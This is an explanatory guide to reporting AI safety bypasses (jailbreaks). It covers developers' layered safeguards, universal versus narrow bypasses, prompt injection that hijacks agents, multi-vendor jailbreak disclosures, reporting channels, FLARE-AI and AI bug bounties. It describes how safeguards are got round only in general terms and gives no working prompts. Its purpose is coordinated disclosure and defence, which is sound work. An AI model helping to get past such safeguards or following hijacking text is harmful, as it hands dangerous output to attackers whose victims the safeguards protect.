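# Reporting and publishing safety bypasses in deployed AI systems

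## What a safety bypass is and how disclosure of software flaws works

A safety bypass, which most people call a jailbreak, is a way of using an AI system that gets past the safeguards meant to stop dangerous or forbidden output. The person who discovers one is the finder, and the company that makes the model and can change its safeguards is the developer. A new bypass is useful both to the developer, who can try to close it, and to anyone who wants the forbidden output, so it matters who hears of it first and how much they learn. People in software security have argued about this, under the name of disclosure, since the late 1980s, and AI developers took most of their disclosure rules from that field.

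### The layers of safeguards

Developers of the most capable models use several layers of safeguards. Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2026, is one example. The first layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests. The second is classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that detect a harmful request or answer and stop the model from responding. The third is access limits, which determine who can use which model. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The last is monitoring, in which the developer searches past use for signs of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access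 to Fable 5*, the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study bypasses and shut them down.

Security engineers call this defence in depth. Every layer misses some attacks, and they hope that the layers don't all miss the same ones. A request that gets past the classifiers still meets a model trained to refuse, and an answer that gets through both still leaves evidence for the monitors to examine. In a full bypass, the user receives the forbidden output. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent this entirely, and aims instead to ensure that bypasses are narrow or take a lot of work to find.

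It is not always clear what counts as a bypass, because developers also block some requests that aren't dangerous. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers should block the two riskier groups, which include writing ransomware and developing exploits (working attacks on a software flaw), and allow benign work such as debugging. The remaining group is low-risk work that helps defenders more than attackers, and the classifiers block a large part of it as a safety margin. Someone can therefore get past a classifier without obtaining anything dangerous. Whether that counts as a bypass has been disputed since within days of Fable 5's launch, when SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker's claim to have broken the model and the company's reply that this was no real jailbreak.

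### Narrow and universal bypasses

A narrow bypass unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, whereas a universal bypass is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden output. Serious harm usually takes several steps. An attacker with a narrow bypass may need to find another for each step, while a universal one is more likely to cover them all. For this reason, Anthropic rates most narrow bypasses as low to moderate in severity, even when they unblock harmful output, and treats universal ones as the main concern.

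By the end of June 2026, nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5 after thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention one that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, to help with cyberattacks. Research by one of the two researchers found tens to hundreds of universal bypasses in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. "Universal" has a different meaning in each case. Anthropic's statements about Fable 5 concern a wide range of cyber capabilities, so a technique could be universal in that sense and still not work for biology, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean a wide variety of harmful queries.

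### Neighbouring problems

A conventional security flaw compromises a computer system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that it exposes secrets, lets someone tamper with the system, or stops it from running. For example, a fault in a chatbot's website that shows one customer another customer's conversations breaches confidentiality. A safety bypass can leave all three properties intact, because the user has only typed something into their own account and received an answer the developer did not want the chatbot to give. OpenAI's policy for numbering security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025) covers threats to the three properties and directs jailbreaks and other safety problems to separate channels.

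In prompt injection, an attacker plants hostile text where another person's AI agent will read it, such as in a web page or an email, and the text hijacks the agent. It is easy to confuse with a bypass because both work through text, but in a bypass the user is the attacker rather than the victim. Prompt injection often breaks confidentiality and then counts as an ordinary vulnerability. For example, a record in the GCVE database describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue from GitLab, a platform for software projects. The finder had reported it through GitLab's bug bounty.

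*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations, and a flaw as a condition that makes such outcomes possible. A bypass recorded only in a researcher's notes is a flaw, but if a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network, the break-in is an incident. The urgency of a report depends on this distinction, and often so does the form the finder has to fill in.

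### How software disclosure developed

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. In response, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) in Pittsburgh. It became the first coordinator, a third party that takes in reports of flaws and passes them to everyone affected. Some researchers thought the existing arrangements were failing, and in 1993 one of them, Scott Chasin, started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose policy was to publish flaws regardless of how the vendor (the software's maker) responded.

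In full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including any proof of concept that demonstrates the attack. The vendor gets less than a day's notice, if any. According to CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, supporters argue that customers learn what is wrong with the products they own and can press the vendor to act. The opposite approach is no disclosure, where all information stays private, sometimes under a confidentiality agreement. Limited disclosure means announcing the flaw but withholding the technical details, to slow attackers down until there is a fix.

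Coordinated disclosure developed as a middle course between these. The finder tells the vendor first and proposes a timeline, and the two publish together once a fix is ready. If the vendor does not answer or will not agree to a date, the finder may publish anyway when the proposed time runs out. People also call this responsible disclosure, a name CERT/CC dislikes. According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the word "responsible" does not settle the dispute between vendors, who consider it irresponsible to publish without a patch, and finders, who consider it irresponsible to be slow with one.

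The threat to publish gives the finder leverage, and a fixed deadline makes the threat credible. The best-known deadline is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies. The team gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fix it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, vendors get seven days instead of 90. The pressure seems to work, since Security Magazine quoted the team in 2020 as saying that vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws it reported within the deadline. But this is Google's own figure, and a lone finder without Google's name could not count on the same response. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, the team also names the affected vendor and product and gives the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but withholds the details.

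Companies meanwhile set up disclosure programmes, which are published channels and rules for reporting flaws. A bug bounty is a disclosure programme that pays for reports. Some governments have since made such channels compulsory for certain organisations. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists US civilian agencies, operators of critical infrastructure in the European Union and, under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, software manufacturers among those required to have them. Since 1999, the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given each publicly known flaw its own number, and later additions sort flaws by root cause and score their severity.

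This disclosure system is under strain even for ordinary software. Participants at a July forum of the CVE Program (2026) complained that they could hardly keep up with the volume of AI-assisted reports, many of them duplicates or false alarms. The system still rests on the workable idea that a flaw is a distinct thing somebody can number, fix and close.

### Why a bypass fits badly

Most software flaws either work on a given version or do not, but safety bypasses are seldom that consistent. A model may refuse a request several times and then answer it. Cattell and colleagues point out that models lack clear exploited and unexploited states, and that everyone expects them to make some mistakes. In their example, a report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, while a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is very useful. By the same reasoning, a single alarming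 chatbot transcript is weak evidence of a bypass, and a success rate over many attempts is stronger evidence. The finder also cannot see which version of the model is running. Once the developer changes something, the finder may be unable to reproduce the result or show that it was ever real.

A programmer repairs a buffer overflow (a program writing past the memory set aside for it) by correcting the faulty lines. To fix a bypass in a model, the developer may have to retrain it or put another filter around it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, quote OpenAI's argument that model security issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and a similar argument from Google. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of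 bypasses from a few examples.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A developer can block a reported technique quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of a report, and it stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, which is a real fix, though not a complete one. But no developer knows how to remove the underlying susceptibility, so the next person who looks for a bypass has a decent chance of finding one. Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than safety bypasses.

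Unlike most software patches, fixes of this kind can also interfere with harmless use. The June classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gave a clearer picture of how much a safeguard can over-block. It reported that an update aimed at false positives had reduced the cases in which a biology question sent the user to a weaker model by about 85%. A developer who weighs these drawbacks in good faith may decide to leave a minor bypass open, which will look like neglect to the person who found it.

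One technique may also work on models from several developers. Longpre and colleagues call such flaws universal because they affect multiple companies, although a "universal bypass" is one that works across different kinds of forbidden output. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each developer separately. Other software has shared flaws too, but the coordinator can usually work out who ships the faulty component. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes a harder case, a warning that every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method, can be fooled by specially crafted inputs. There was no vendor to notify, because the inventors of the method had deployed nothing and nobody had a list of the products that used it.

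Safety bypasses are hardest to fix in open-weight models. The developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, make users add a new classifier, or see how people use them. A private report can therefore do little beyond improving the next release.

CERT/CC observes that companies selling software as an online service can often get a fix to most customers quickly. When a model runs only on the developer's own servers, users likewise have nothing to install, so there is little reason for the extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches.

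### Coordinated flaw disclosure and the case against it

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues concluded that AI needed its own version of the software disclosure process. They proposed "coordinated flaw disclosure", which uses "flaw" as a broader term than "vulnerability". CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A flaw is any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Both bias against a group of people and a bypass can be flaws.

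The definition only works if somebody has written down the intent and scope, so the proposal requires a fuller model card, the document in which a developer describes a model. If the card states that the whole system blocks hate speech, a way to obtain hate speech is reportable, but the same output is not a flaw if the card states that the model has no protections. The finder submits sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour violates the card, and may also reject the report on statistical grounds. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data from the developer without a public dispute. Accepted samples stay on file for automatic re-testing, because a problem fixed in one version can return in a later one. If many people come to use a general-purpose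 model for something the card never mentioned, a "common use" clause brings that use into scope.

The panel is the strongest part of the proposal because it takes the final decision away from the company with the most to lose. The model card is weaker because Cattell and colleagues want its scope section to exclude known issues that the developer has no intent or ability to resolve within a year. Developers already say that bypasses are unavoidable, so a developer could exclude the whole category, leaving a panel bound by the card with little to rule on. Cattell and colleagues were particularly concerned with bias and other ethical failures, which may be why they don't address this gap. Longpre and colleagues avoid it by defining a flaw as anything that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

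Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view, that none of this is necessary. On this view, an attack should be judged by whether it violates a security property, regardless of its mechanism. If a command leaks private data, the company should pay for the report whether the command went through a database or a language model. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive letters, and on this view AI is different mostly because people now expect companies to prevent harm. Most companies appear to agree, or at least have not acted otherwise. Of the 264 AI vendors in the study, 82% had no disclosure rules specific to AI.

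NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* reaches a similar position. It argues that CVE numbers are meant to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, while susceptibility to hostile prompts is common to models as a class, so users could not act on a number attached to one model. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately sabotaged through its training data.

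This is hard to fault as an account of what belongs in the CVE list, but it leaves the finder of a bypass with nowhere to report it. NVIDIA argues that when a hostile prompt succeeds, the failure lies in the surrounding application, which did not detect or contain it. On a hosted model, that application includes the developer's own classifiers and monitoring, which suggests that the finder should report the bypass to the developer. The spell-checker comparison also fails here, because Anthropic relied on safeguards against misuse when it released Fable 5, and no one releases a spell-checker on that basis. A bypass is evidence about whether those safeguards work.

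## Choosing where to report a bypass and what to put in the report

Most reporting channels accept only some kinds of flaw, so the finder first has to work out which kind a bypass is. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an outside evaluator of AI systems, divides the flaws it finds into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and clearly undesirable, give malicious actors meaningful help towards near-term harm, and have a feasible technical fix. Transluce counts universal bypasses and those that unlock offensive cyber or biological capabilities as security vulnerabilities, and tells the developer about them before publishing. It treats most other weaknesses in a model's safeguards as behavioural flaws. The feasible-fix condition is awkward because people disagree about whether bypasses can be fixed, but the division gives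 a finder a rough idea of what is urgent.

In FLARE-AI, a study and reporting system, Longpre and colleagues separate flaws from incidents by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The distinction affects where the report should go, since some recipients deal only with incidents.

### Who can fix it

The model's developer is the obvious place to report a bypass, but the weakness may be in another company's product that uses the model. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are available on Anthropic's website and in products such as the code editor Cursor. If a bypass works in Cursor, the weak safeguard may belong to either company. The finder can get some idea of which by trying the same thing on Anthropic's website. If it works there too, Anthropic needs to know about it.

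In *What Vegas Told Us About lookup.disclose.io, and What We Changed* (2026), the disclosure project Disclose.io warned that a company with no authority over a system may mistake a report about it for unsolicited scanning and send a hostile reply. The project runs a free lookup tool that takes a web address, a software package or a company name and returns the place to report a flaw. At two security conferences in Las Vegas in August 2026, testers found that the tool sometimes named the wrong owner. For example, it traced an organisation's GitHub page to Microsoft and a customer's server to the company hosting it. The project reported in the same piece that it fixed these errors within days. A finder can easily make the same mistake with a shop's chatbot that runs on someone else's model, and the lookup tool helps only once the finder knows whose model it is.

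Other developers may need to know as well, but finders are badly placed to work out which ones. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, noted that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't looking across all the other vendors for the same weakness.

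### The possible recipients

CERT/CC usually recommends contacting the vendor first. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, two companies that run disclosure programmes for others, and Google has its own form. OpenAI also has a "Report Content" form for output that breaks its policies, and because its channels overlap, a finder may not know which to use. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its bounty programme, and sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. Many companies offer only an email address. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel consider this inadequate because a finder should be able to report anonymously and stay in touch while the developer reproduces and fixes the flaw.

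A finder who gets no answer, or whose bypass affects several developers, can turn to CERT/CC. Its experts and the institute's AI security team review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, finders may use a pseudonym, but the centre shares their contact details with vendors and credits them in publications unless they object. A finder should first check whether a confidentiality agreement forbids reporting to CERT/CC.

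Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not there is a patch. It may publish earlier or later if attackers are already using the flaw, or if the threat is especially serious or trivial. A finder who wants more time for a fix should say so at the start.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates disclosure of flaws that threaten critical infrastructure. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers AI. CISA validates the report, assesses the risk with the vendor, coordinates a fix, gives users time to apply it and then publishes a CVE record and an advisory. If the vendor doesn't respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact them. It does not put these reports through the Vulnerability Equities Process, in which US agencies decide whether to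 keep a flaw secret for their own use. CISA's focus on infrastructure and CVE records makes it a poor match for most chatbot bypasses, though it would suit a bypass in an AI system that helps to run a power grid.

CISA used to take these reports through VINCE, a portal that CERT/CC hosts. On 17 September 2026, CISA opened its own portal, VINCE-NT (French 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CERT/CC still accepts reports through VINCE, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT.

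Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, a bug bounty for generative AI. 0DIN's staff coordinate disclosure with the affected vendors, publish an index of disclosed flaws, and offer defenders a scanner and a live feed of new threats. MITRE, a US nonprofit, collects reports of attacks on AI systems for ATLAS, its knowledge base of real-world attack methods and defences.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database (AIID) are catalogues of problems with AI systems. AVID's maintainers collect failures and vulnerabilities that users submit, while AIID's mostly collect incidents already reported in the news. Neither group can change a model's safeguards. Both publish what they collect, so a finder who sends them the details of an unfixed bypass may unintentionally cause full disclosure. The databases are better suited to recording bypasses that have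 been fixed or harm that is already public.

### The survey of reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academic researchers. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had found. The table gives the main results of the comparison.

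| Reporting system | Accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (Report Content) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
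| CISA (incident form) | Security incidents | 18–20 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | No | Yes | No |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| AIID | All kinds | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a public incident repository | All kinds | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| OECD framework, not open to the public | All kinds | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |

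Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, 9 allow public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Those 8 include any system whose operator has a process for sharing reports, regardless of how often it is used. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors.

They identified five design challenges from this work. One is that people who find flaws often don't know the reporting channels exist. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not heard of these channels, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. This evidence comes from conversations, mostly with people in North America and Europe, so it can't be used to estimate a percentage. Ordinary users are unlikely to know more than these researchers, who study AI flaws.

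Operators also accept different kinds of flaw and sort them into incompatible categories, so a finder has to read each operator's rules closely and may still be unsure whether a flaw is in scope. The forms collect very different amounts of information, with 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and 53 on MITRE's. A long form helps the recipient act quickly but discourages finders from reporting.

The remaining two challenges can do more damage than a badly designed form. The lack of coordination leaves other developers exposed, and the lack of guidance on material that is illegal to possess can put the finder in legal danger.

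### Telling several developers about one bypass

In 2025 David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported to CERT/CC a bypass that worked on services from many developers. CERT/CC's note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists when each company was notified: Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. CERT/CC published the note on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days' warning and X had 17.

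At publication, only DeepSeek had a statement on file. It called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services to stop the bypasses, but it listed the status of the other six companies as unknown. It also named Microsoft's Copilot as affected without listing any notification to Microsoft. CERT/CC notified seven companies, which would have been a lot of work for two individuals, but readers can't tell from its note which companies fixed what.

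The finder can also notify each organization separately. Suppose a bypass affects models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the finder also wants to tell CERT/CC. Anthropic's form has 5 required fields, Google's has 8 or 9, OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has 4 and CERT/CC's has 13. The total is 30 or 31 fields, many of them for the same facts. If the bypass belongs on OpenAI's Report Content form instead of its Bugcrowd form, the total is between 32 and 36.

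FLARE-AI has six required fields. The comparison makes it look slightly better than it is, because a thorough FLARE-AI report can run to 30 fields, about as many as four bare-minimum reports. But the saving grows with the number of recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

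The FLARE-AI form has eight steps. In the first, the finder answers the two questions about harm and bad intent, and a third about child sexual abuse material. The second step covers optional contact details and the affected system. The finder then describes the flaw and its effects, and can add evidence, the policies it may violate and any plans to publish. The form shows only the questions that fit the finder's earlier answers. In the last step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it.

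FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on what the finder enters: the developer of any model named, CERT/CC if there is a security vulnerability, and incident databases if harm has already happened. It writes the report in a standard machine-readable format, which it can convert to suit different recipients, and sends it through their APIs or official email addresses. It is designed to give developers the full technical details and incident databases only public information. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its server, which leaves the finder in control and avoids creating a central store of working bypasses that someone could steal.

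Not all of this is in operation. When Zhu and colleagues launched FLARE-AI on 1 July 2026, it was a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Carnegie Mellon University confirmed that it connects to CERT/CC's VINCE portal, but CISA now takes reports only through VINCE-NT, so a report sent this way probably won't reach CISA. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped design FLARE-AI, but that doesn't mean they accept reports from it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage. A cautious finder would use FLARE-AI to prepare the report and then send it directly to the developers.

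Making reports easier to send could also overwhelm the people who read them. In the Wired article *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury of the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence called FLARE-AI potentially useful but warned of a flood of reports, many of them not serious. Chowdhury also said that such a scheme needs credible organisations behind it. In ordinary software, some open-source maintainers have already stopped accepting AI-generated reports because they received so many, according to *Before you file that AI bug report, OpenAI has some advice* (Otto, 2026).

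Bypass reports are especially prone to duplication because a small change of wording can make an old bypass look new. Security researchers raised this problem with Longpre and colleagues, and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports rather than their exact text. Without such a tool, sending every report to a dozen recipients would also send each of them the near-duplicates.

Knight described a June 2026 bill by US Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on it. The bill would help with the credibility problem Chowdhury raised, but somebody would still have to sort the reports.

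### What makes a report usable

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's name, version and mode (such as extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer), the access route, and the finder's location, which determines the local laws that apply. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name but not for the other details, so the finder has to add them. The access route matters because a developer may run different safeguards on its website and its API, and a product such as Cursor can add its own.

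The finder should also give the date, time and any session identifier so that the developer can look up the exchange in its logs. A precise time may also be the only way to determine later which version was running.

The report should then give instructions for reproducing the bypass and a success rate. Longpre and Appel recommend measuring how often the undesirable output appears for relevant prompts. For example, a finder who tries 50 times and gets the forbidden output 31 times should report both numbers and include the failures. A developer that then tries twice and gets two refusals has less reason to dismiss the report. The finder should also say whether the attempts covered one forbidden request or many, since this is the main evidence of whether the bypass is narrow or universal.

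Evidence of harm means the output itself, who it could harm and whether it has already harmed anyone. Academic researchers asked Longpre and colleagues to separate harm to individuals from harm to society, because a problem that is minor in one conversation, such as subtle misinformation, can be serious across millions. It also helps to name the policy the output violates and describe what the model should have done. FLARE-AI's designers renamed their "Policy violations" field to "Potential policy violations" after hearing that the original label sounded as if the finder was admitting wrongdoing.

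Finders should present any theory about a bypass's cause as a guess, because someone outside the company usually can't know whether the training data or a hidden instruction caused it.

Recipients also want to know whether the bypass is public or soon will be, because this changes how quickly they must act. Only CERT/CC and Google ask for this information. When reporting to anyone else, the finder should volunteer it and list the other companies and agencies that have received the report, so that no recipient assumes it is the only one.

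### Child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material, whether real or AI-generated, is an exception to the usual advice about evidence. Possessing or submitting it can be a crime whatever the person's motive, so the finder should not attach even a screenshot of it to a report to a developer, a coordinator or a database. Child-safety experts told Longpre and colleagues that detailed evidence should be submitted to the appropriate authorities, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, according to their instructions.

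Of the 12 systems in the survey, only AIID's came with guidance on this, although Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content. FLARE-AI asks about such material, and a finder who answers yes sees where to report it and cannot continue. The experts had also suggested letting the finder file a stripped-down report that names the model and flags the risk, with no prompts or images, but Longpre and colleagues chose to block all reports of such material. This is safer for the finder, but the developer won't learn of the bypass through FLARE-AI.

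## What bug bounties for AI models accept and pay

Few AI developers pay people who report bypasses, though many software companies pay for reports of flaws. AI developers' bounties mostly cover flaws in the software around the model. The two that cover bypasses pay only for universal ones that get the model to give dangerous biological information.

### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues took their sample of 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. To find each company's reporting rules, they used search engines and checked bug bounty platforms and security.txt files, which websites use to tell people where to report flaws. They sorted the rules by what each company accepted, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

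The study found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors (36%). Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% had disclosure programmes that paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Among companies that make models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel.

Eleven vendors mentioned bypasses in their rules, and 3 accepted them while 8 excluded them. That is too few vendors for the percentage to mean much, but other kinds of flaw were accepted much more often. Vendors accepted model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or its weights, in 9 of 10 cases, and prompt injection in 10 of 14. Companies seem more willing to pay for flaws that threaten their own property or a customer's data, which bypasses usually don't.

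A vendor whose rules don't mention bypasses may still accept reports of them. The rules for the code editor Cursor did not mention AI flaws, but the company had fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have also added AI categories to their report forms, so a finder can file under the right heading without knowing whether the company wants the report. The study had no access to private programmes, which at least ten vendors ran.

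A company that welcomes AI reports doesn't necessarily pay for bypasses. Piao and colleagues counted nine "active supporters", which encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Google and Meta are among the nine, and both exclude bypasses.

Only 33 bounties published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for conventional flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional flaws.

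### Whether the reasons for excluding bypasses hold up

Eight vendors said they excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, five because it could not be reproduced, four because they considered the risk low and two because no patch was possible. These counts cover hallucinations and offensive output as well as bypasses. Google's reasons for excluding bypasses specifically were that they affect only the user's own session and may not be feasible to prevent completely.

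A company has no reason to pay for a report that a chatbot swears at a user who asked it to, because this affects only the user's own session. But the victims of serious misuse are usually not users of the system. If a criminal gets a model to write ransomware, the harm falls on the people whose files it encrypts, and the safeguard was meant to protect them.

Nobody can prevent bypasses completely, but developers can block individual techniques, as Anthropic did in June 2026, and a bounty pays for one flaw at a time. Google's argument would be stronger if it were about cost. Anthropic's security bounty, like many others, pays once for several vulnerabilities that have the same underlying cause. If the underlying cause of every bypass is that models are susceptible to hostile prompts, a developer that applied this rule strictly would pay for only the first bypass, while one that applied it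 loosely would pay for every rewording. A developer that wants to pay for bypasses therefore needs its own rule for what counts as new.

The travel company Skyscanner described some AI problems as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is fair if a company never undertook to prevent the behaviour, but it is a poor excuse for a developer that has published what its safeguards should stop. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it listed the cyber activities that the classifiers should block, from ransomware to attacks on the internet's routing system. Someone who gets the model to help with one of these can cite the list to show that the safeguards failed.

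Lack of impact is the best of the reasons for excluding bypasses, because many of them produce nothing that a search engine wouldn't. Asana, which makes workplace software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". But this justifies rejecting individual reports, not the whole category. Some finders also can't show impact, since an outsider can hardly prove that a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work. The developer can solve this by setting the questions itself and having experts judge the answers, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic do in biology.

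### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI's security bounty, launched in April 2023, covers flaws in its software and infrastructure. In March 2025 OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000, and in November 2026 it raised the lower rewards too. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with every bonus. Researchers can earn bonuses for good reports, repeated participation and testing new features.

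Finders usually receive much less than the maximum. In March 2026, before the increase, DIGIT reported 417 rewarded flaws and an average payment over the previous three months of $590.95.

The November increase was for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, not for bypasses. The company has good reason to pay well for software vulnerabilities. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. But the gap between what OpenAI pays for a break-in and what it pays for a bypass is now wider for most kinds of misuse.

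The second programme is the Safety Bug Bounty, which OpenAI (2026) launched on 25 March for AI problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. Bypasses are out of scope, with a possible exception for flaws that open a direct path to user harm and can be fixed with specific steps, which OpenAI may pay for case by case. OpenAI's examples of bypasses that would not qualify include getting the model to be rude or to repeat information that is easy to find online.

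Someone with a serious bypass could try to use this exception, but would be taking a chance. OpenAI has not published a price for such a report, and "user harm" is an odd description of misuse by the user. The requirement for a specific fix is also hard to meet when the finder can't see how the safeguards work.

OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports quick to check. If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it five times has about a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attack that works 5% of the time would need 68 attempts for the same chance. But the threshold is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker plants hostile text where 1,000 agents will read it and it works on 5% of them, the attacker has hijacked 50 agents. A similar rule for bypasses would have the same problem, because a user can keep trying.

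OpenAI does pay for bypasses in its third programme, the private Bio Bounty, which developed from a series of short contests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical questions from a clean chat without setting off moderation. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize, although OpenAI could still make smaller awards at its discretion. This contest covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

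On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal bypass to $50,000. The programme covers frontier models from GPT-5.6 onwards. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a confidentiality agreement if OpenAI accepts them.

A permanent programme is a clear improvement, because bypasses can appear at any time, but some subjects are still not covered. A universal bypass that gets an OpenAI model to help with cyberattacks does not qualify for the biology challenge, however dangerous it is. The finder would have to rely on the case-by-case exception in the Safety Bug Bounty or hope for another of OpenAI's occasional private campaigns.

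### Anthropic's programmes

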